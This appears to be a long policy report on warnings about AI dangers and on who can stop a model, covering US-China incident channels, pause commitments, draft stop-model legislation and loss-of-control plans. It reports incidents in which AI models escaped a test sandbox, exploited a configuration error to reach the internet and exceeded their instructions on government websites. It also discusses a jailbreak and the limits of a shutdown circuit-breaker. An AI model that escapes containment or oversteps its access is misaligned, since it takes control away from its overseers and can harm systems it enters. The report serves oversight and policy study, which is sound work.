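On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of the first known COVID-19 cases from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January. The International Health Regulations call for at least an initial reply within 24 hours, but WHO cannot fine a state for being late.

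Honest reporting can also hurt a country's economy. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, and Britain announced a suspension of flights the next day. Other countries soon followed. The Regulations call for states to justify such restrictions but provide no compensation to the country that gave the warning.

Suppose that reporting an outbreak would cost a country $2 billion in lost trade and tourism. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the outbreak will be discovered anyway, which would cost it $5 billion. Silence therefore costs $1 billion on average, so a government that cares only about its own losses will hide the outbreak. If outside monitoring raised the chance of discovery to 60%, silence would cost $3 billion on average and the government should report. It should also report if the chance stayed at 20% but other countries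 restricted trade and travel less, cutting the cost of reporting to $500 million.

The International Health Regulations rely partly on outside monitoring, since WHO can act on unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them. Similar monitoring would help with AI, because a state that discloses an AI accident may reveal what its models can do, embarrass a leading company or give a rival a reason to retaliate. The state has less to gain from silence if the rival is likely to find out anyway.

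### The American and Chinese channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. They had just held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese account of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers the channel in one sentence. The White House version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses President Trump's term "super intelligence". Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline or names a recipient.

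On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let the United States and China promptly warn each other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, there was still no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

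Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Trump announced on his return that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The two governments scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

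| | Nuclear accidents (1986) | Disease outbreaks (current Regulations) | AI incidents (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and matter for another state's radiological safety | Yes to two of four questions, or a listed disease | "AI incidents", undefined |
| Deadline | Forthwith | 24 hours after assessment | None in the September texts; "promptly", according to Bessent |
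| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | WHO | The other government; no office named |
| Record | Few clear tests; no notice over ruthenium in 2017 | Mixed; late information on COVID-19, quick notice of Omicron | No publicly known use by the November summit |

A channel without rules still has some value. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, argues that if AI agents from one country entered sensitive infrastructure in the other, that country's government would have no clear way to show that it had not ordered an attack. A familiar contact could at least explain what had happened. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urge the two governments to develop a habit of talking before they need it. Even with a phone line, either government may refuse to talk. After the United States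 shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about which incidents would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects notice when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the governments will focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger is better for a first message because the receiving country may be able to stop the agent before it does damage. Chan's could determine when senior officials get involved. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants both countries' leaders told quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems.

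A government also can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the likely culprits. If the target had been a Chinese company, the US government could not have explained the attack during that week. Lee and Hedlin therefore argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that reporting by companies is the more urgent problem. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September does not fill the gap in American federal law, because it does not require them to report to regulators. In China, the state has broad power over technology companies, but several agencies share oversight of AI and no specialised central body evaluates its safety.

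The two governments could agree on a procedure without a treaty. When officials have good reason to think that an AI agent from their country has entered a system in the other, they would have 24 hours to send its network addresses, the time it was active and the steps taken to stop it. Technical staff on the other side would confirm receipt and block the agent. The message would not count as an admission of fault, and the two offices would practise the exchange every few months. Neither side would have to reveal how its models work, which matters because, as VOA notes, Trump does not want to share America's technological lead.

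### Warnings that could help an attacker

A full public account of the virus company's result would help terrorists as well as defenders, and even a vague account would show terrorists which model to try. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls true information that could enable harm an "information hazard".

Delaying disclosure works best when defenders can fix the problem in the meantime. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that directs internet users to the right websites. He worked in secret with software makers, who released a fix on 8 July, and he planned to withhold the details of the flaw until August. Another researcher guessed the details within two weeks, and attack software soon followed. The delay still helped because many operators had already installed the fix.

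A delay in warning the public needs an end date because attackers may find the flaw themselves. If they have a 1% chance of finding it each day, the chance that they have found it is 26% after 30 days and about 60% after 90. The company should therefore base the length of the delay on how quickly defenders can install the fix, and should warn everyone sooner if an attack begins.

Partial disclosure means describing the danger and the precautions but leaving out the method. In late 2011, an American advisory board asked two research teams to publish their studies this way. The studies examined how the H5N1 bird flu virus could be made to spread between ferrets. Public health researchers wanted the missing details, but there was no workable system for deciding who should get them. The board reversed its advice after the teams revised their papers, and both were published in full in 2012. Partial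 disclosure therefore needs a list of recipients, and someone with authority to approve them, before a difficult case arises.

For the virus company, most of the warning should be confidential. A government coordinator could give the health agency the full result and tell DNA suppliers only which orders need extra checks. Other developers might need to know which type of safeguard failed. The public could do little with the details. Once naming the company no longer helped attackers find a usable model, people could still be told that it had found a possible biological risk, restricted access and informed the authorities.

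Secrecy is harder to justify if the model's weights are already public and people are misusing them, because attackers then know about the danger and secrecy mainly keeps defenders ignorant. If a virus is spreading, doctors and the public immediately need to know the symptoms and how to avoid infection, even if the method of making the virus stays secret.

Companies could also use secrecy to hide embarrassing failures. Someone outside the company should therefore approve each decision to withhold information, record the reason and set a date to review the decision. While the information is secret, neither the company nor the government may give false reassurance. They may say that they cannot discuss the details, but saying "there is no danger" would repeat the mistake made in L'Aquila.

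### When the company benefits from its own warning

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a model that generated text, because people might misuse it. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released smaller versions first and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The February announcement gave outsiders few ways to check how dangerous the model was, though the later release doesn't show that the company's caution was insincere.

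A warning can attract customers and investors by suggesting that a model is unusually powerful, or encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in frontier development in September, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. A slowdown might protect the leading companies from competitors, but it would also delay their own products. Their motives alone don't show whether they are right. Governments have interests too. Bessent, for example, describes the lead of American laboratories as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

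A company's warning is informative only to the extent that the company is more likely to give it when the danger is real. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. The company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and, because warnings bring publicity, 60% of the time if it were safe. Its warning then raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to only about 14%. If an independent laboratory also flags the model, using a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the probability rises to about 57%.

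A warning is also more convincing if the company stops selling the model at a real cost to itself than if it advertises an exclusive version the same day. Restricted access is harder to interpret because it can both prevent misuse and make the product more desirable.

A company that warns of a catastrophic risk from advanced AI should publish a precise claim that others could prove wrong, the comparison it used, the number of people or trials, and the results that count against the claim. It should also disclose what it stands to gain, what it has done to reduce the danger and what it wants others to do. If some evidence is too dangerous to publish, a qualified outsider should examine it in confidence and publicly state whether it supports the claim. The same standard should apply when a company says its product is safe, because it usually has even more to gain from saying so.

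Who should give the warning depends on how urgent it is. If the company's agents are inside a hospital's computers, the company should immediately call the hospital and tell the authorities, without waiting for anyone to verify its motives. A public agency should normally be the one to warn the public about what a new model might do, after independent testers have checked the evidence. The testers should publish their own short assessment so that people can see whether the agency has exaggerated or played down the risk.

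That requires testers with enough money and freedom to disagree. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US federal testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to Sputnik. An auditor could check a company's claims before they reach the public, but the contract would have to let the auditor publish any disagreement. If the agency does nothing, the company and the testers should be free to publish the non-hazardous part of the warning after a short fixed period, such as 14 days.

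## What a warning obliges developers and governments to do

A developer meets its duty to warn by getting a message to the right people in time, even if it leaves a dangerous model running. A separate duty to act falls on whoever has the power to reduce the danger, and requires them to take a reasonable step such as adding filters, restricting access or withdrawing the model. A university laboratory that repeats the virus trial can do little beyond reporting its result, but the company can switch the model off the same day.

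Most warnings don't justify switching a model off, because the cost-loss rule requires much more evidence for costly precautions. For warnings that might justify it, a law or policy has to specify who may stop the model, on what evidence and for how long. Until 2026, developers decided most of these questions themselves.

### Promises to pause

Many frontier safety policies contain if-then commitments, in which a developer names a capability and promises a specific response if a model reaches it. The virus company might promise, "If a trial shows that our model gives a clear advantage in planning a dangerous virus, we will not release it until our filters block 99% of test requests." Outsiders could check whether the company had kept this promise, because it states a trigger, an action and a condition for release.

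Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The original wording, which appears in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training temporarily if its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures.

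Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, with rules for external review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the company has replaced hard commitments with its own judgement of whether the benefits exceed the risks, though thezvi prefers an open withdrawal to a silent breach later. Some people had relied on the old promise, and one participant in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

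Anthropic's reasons are understandable, but a promise to pause matters most when the company has the most to lose by pausing. If the company can drop the promise at that point, nobody else can rely on it when making plans. California's law requires large developers to follow their policies but lets them change those policies, so it doesn't solve this problem.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, mostly after its own systems misbehaved. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment.

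Accounts of the cause of OpenAI's September pause differ. NTB's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links it to agents that exceeded their instructions on US government websites, while The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* links it to a research model that exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

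OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The main purposes are to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

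| Decision | Stated reason | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Escape from a test environment | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Agents exceeding their limits | Training of its most capable models | About six days |
| OpenAI, September | Poor safety results | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced |
| Anthropic, November | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

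Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the longer delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator could provide better evidence by publicly confirming the planned and actual dates. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators,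 according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

These cases show that companies will sometimes stop without a legal order, even to their own disadvantage, but not that a company would stop because an outsider warned it, or stay stopped while a rival overtook it. In every case the company judged the evidence and chose when to restart. Its interests also limit how long it can wait. If the virus company needed six months to build adequate filters, a six-week pause would end long before they were ready.

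### The June 2026 export-control directive

The US government stopped two models in June 2026 without any statute designed for the purpose. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive did not order a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*), but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

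The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It argued that withdrawing models for this reason would halt almost all new releases across the industry. It still supported a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

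This account comes from a company that was losing sales, which is a reason for some caution. But even if the government was right about the jailbreak, the order was badly suited to the danger. Export controls depend on a user's nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using the models.

The government lifted the controls around 1 July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. The government can therefore act within hours, which would be useful in a real emergency, but a company may not know what evidence would get the restrictions on its model lifted.

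### Proposals for a power to stop models

Several proposals in Congress would replace this improvised power with written rules. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care", according to Reuters. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers for evidence that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

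Such a duty would work well in the case of the virus company's inconclusive trial. The company would have to explain why it was reasonable to leave several hundred employees with access while it ran a second trial, and the Secretary would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. But the power to ask for evidence does not include the power to stop a model, so the bill would also need to state what happens if the company's explanation is inadequate.

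Anthropic's draft bill includes a power to stop models but makes it hard to use. According to Reuters' summary of a Politico report, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

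The bill would cover only the largest developers and override some state laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Its 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the evaluators finish, so if they saw an alarming result in the first week of a three-month assessment, they could wait until the end to report it. The deadline should start when they have good reason to believe that the risk exists.

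A letter from 20 organisations, published on 16 September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), deals more with standards than with emergencies. It asks the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. It also calls for mandatory independent audits and for Congress to let states go further than federal law. Binding standards would let a regulator act on a missing safeguard before a catastrophe was imminent.

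Senator Maria Cantwell released a similar but broader framework on 7 October. Under it, NIST, the federal standards institute, would write standards for models capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check compliance before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* welcomes the role for NIST because its standards are usually voluntary. But the framework calls for enforceable standards, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. A bill would have to settle whether the standards are binding, because an audit against a voluntary standard would not by itself stop a release.

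Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two other bills that would directly give a cabinet secretary the power to stop models.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Senate duty of care | Not settled | Lack of reasonable precautions |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk above its casualty or damage threshold |
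| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents that a system causes |
| Civil-society letter | Left to Congress | Failure to meet binding government standards |
| Cantwell's framework | Left to later legislation | Failure to meet federal standards or pass an audit |

In Europe, the Commission already has the power to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

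### Prospects after the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. President Trump opposes new restrictions, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each house. If everyone votes, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join the Democrats.

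AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on a bill's main elements or on whether it should override state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without its Republican co-author. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. An incident-reporting requirement seems more likely to pass than a power to stop models, because it costs companies less and members of both parties have sponsored it, but it too could fail if the parties can't agree on state laws.

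### Whether a lone pause makes things worse

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A careful company that pauses alone may also lose its lead to a careless rival. That could increase the total risk, depending on how much safer the pause makes the company and how much it helps the rival.

Suppose a careful company has a 70% chance of being first to build a very powerful system, with a 2% risk of catastrophe if it is first. A rival has the other 30%, with a 4% risk. The overall risk is 2.6% (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4%). A pause would halve the careful company's risk to 1% but improve the rival's chances of being first. If the rival's chances rose to 40%, the overall risk would fall to 2.2%. If they rose to 60%, it would increase to 2.8%. The pause reduces the overall risk as long as the rival's chances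 stay below about 53%.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so a company can easily choose numbers that favour continuing. The argument also assumes that the company's racing doesn't speed up its rivals. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks it does. The argument is weakest when the danger comes from the company's own systems. If its agents are breaking into other people's computers, for example, a rival's carelessness doesn't justify letting them continue.

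A rule that applied to every company would avoid much of the problem. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a capability ceiling and not exceed it until they can monitor their models better. The ceiling could be set by how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where a lower score is better. Exame reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that Pachocki thinks unknown new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

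But companies use different data, so their scores are not comparable, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants to use several measures. This is still only a proposal, and an agreement between competitors would also need someone to check compliance.

### How much evidence should stop a model

The imminent-risk standard in Anthropic's bill might not be met until it is too late. A government could probably show that a risk was imminent if a terrorist group was using the model to make a virus. It would struggle to show this from the virus trial, even if a second trial gave a clear result, because it might not know of anyone planning an attack. The Strasbourg judges took a better approach in the Istanbul methane case, where they treated a danger as immediate because it already existed. A statute could define "imminent" in the same way.

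Amodei now supports a lower bar. In November he called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match, according to WPXI. Under such a rule, the government would have to show what the model can do and which safeguards are missing, but it would not have to find an attacker first.

A low bar has its own dangers, because officials could use it to punish a company that criticised the president, help a favoured competitor or look decisive after a frightening news story. They could also make an honest mistake. The June directive shows why this matters, since the letter gave no specific details and Anthropic could only infer which report had prompted it.

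A better law would require stronger evidence for longer orders to withdraw a model. Suppose withdrawal costs $10 million a day and misuse of the model could cause a loss of $10 billion. If a 14-day order gives the company enough time to prevent the loss, the order costs $140 million and is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 1.4%. If preventing the loss takes 180 days, the order costs $1.8 billion and the probability must be above 18%.

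The Secretary of Commerce could therefore issue a 14-day order on reasonable suspicion, but would have to give written reasons. A judge would have to approve any extension, on stronger evidence, after hearing from the company and an independent technical expert. If some evidence were classified, an expert with security clearance could examine it. The order should state what the company must do to get its model back. The government should not be able to renew the order on the same evidence.

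Requiring a judge's order protects companies from political pressure, but under Anthropic's bill only the Commerce Department can ask for one. If the Commerce Secretary ignored a clear warning from the health department, nothing would happen. Other agencies should be able to go to the judge if Commerce has not acted within, say, 48 hours.

### Liability for ignoring a warning

Someone who can't stop a model may still be able to make the company pay for ignoring a warning. Under ordinary negligence law, victims generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their injury. A warning makes it easier to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, because it can no longer say the danger was unforeseeable.

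Suppose a researcher tells the virus company that a common trick defeats its filters, and a fix would cost far less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If the company did nothing and an attack followed, victims would still have to prove that the attacker used the trick and that the fix would have stopped him.

Several proposals would make such cases easier to bring. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers (Crowell & Moring). Cantwell's framework includes legal accountability for foreseeable harm. On the same day, a House Democrat released another draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

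Liability could also encourage companies to avoid receiving warnings. A company might close the address to which researchers report flaws, or tell its engineers not to read the messages. The law should therefore require each large developer to maintain a reporting channel and record its response to each credible warning. It should also treat the developer as knowing whatever arrives through that channel. A company that investigated promptly and reasonably concluded that a warning was wrong should have a good defence, even if the warning later turned out to be right.

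The prospect of a lawsuit will not deter a company that expects to go bankrupt after a catastrophe, or one that would be worth nothing if it lost the AI race. Governments are harder to sue, although the Istanbul case shows that a state can be responsible under human rights law for ignoring a warning. Liability works best for smaller failures, which a company can afford to pay for and may repeat.

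### Plans for a loss of control

Some warnings will leave no time for a hearing. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a plan for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. Under the plan, responders first contain the system by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or power. They then remove the threat before restoring services, because otherwise the system could start again.

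The plan treats accidents differently from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For a system that adapts to the response, he recommends steps that officials authorise one at a time. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. More severe ones include shutting down networks or data centres, and the most extreme is cutting off the power supply, which could kill people who depend on medical equipment.

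OpenAI's Control Room is the simplest kind of circuit-breaker. According to The Insider, the software that runs OpenAI's research models cannot produce an answer without authorization from Control Room. If staff or an automated monitor stops a task, the model stops within 35 seconds. Frontier research models also stop if Control Room fails, which is the right default. But an agent that takes ten actions a second could take up to 350 more actions before it stopped, and Control Room cannot stop a copy of the model on somebody else's computers.

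Responders may not know at first whether they face an accident or a system that is resisting them. They should therefore use the minimally disruptive, reversible measures immediately and work out the cause afterwards. Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, so a government would have to add rules on who can declare an emergency and on what evidence.

Each institution needs its own part of the shutdown plan. A developer should have people on every shift who can stop a model without a sales manager's approval, and should test the shutdown regularly. Cloud companies should know whose shutdown orders they must obey. Hospitals and power companies should be able to run temporarily without their AI systems, since officials will hesitate to order a shutdown that could kill patients. A government should decide in advance which minister can order a local shutdown and which decisions need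 the head of government, and name deputies for both.

A plan that gives these jobs to people with no legal power would fail. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, for example, intends to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. It can gather information and advise Congress, but it can't order anyone to shut a system down.

### A credible warning that nobody can enforce

Suppose the virus company releases its model in the United States, and a university laboratory repeats the trial with more people and this time finds that the model gives a clear advantage. The laboratory tells the company, the health department and the Commerce Department. The company replies that its safety policy only requires it to "consider" such results, and that it has done so. The health department can prepare hospitals but has no power over software. Commerce cannot use the procedures in the FRONTIER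 Act or Anthropic's bill because both are still proposals. Nobody is ill yet, so no victim can sue.

The company can still withdraw its model, and the release isn't reasonable just because company policy allows it. The company should at least restrict the model's answers about dangerous viruses until it has checked the new result. If it refuses, officials should do whatever their existing powers allow. The health department could ask DNA suppliers to check orders more carefully, and government agencies could stop using the model. If the company stays silent, the laboratory and the health department should warn the public, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

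Officials might use a legal power meant for another purpose, as the government did in June. That could gain time, but an order aimed at foreign users would leave the model available to Americans, and a court might overturn it. Governments should not rely on an existing law happening to apply.

Congress could require a named official to respond to warnings even before it agrees on a power to stop models. The official would have 48 hours to act, refuse with written reasons, or send the warning to an office with the necessary power. If no such office existed, the official would have to tell congressional leaders which power was missing. In Tyrnauz, such a duty would have forced someone to decide whether to pay for the lookouts that the Mountain Institute requested.
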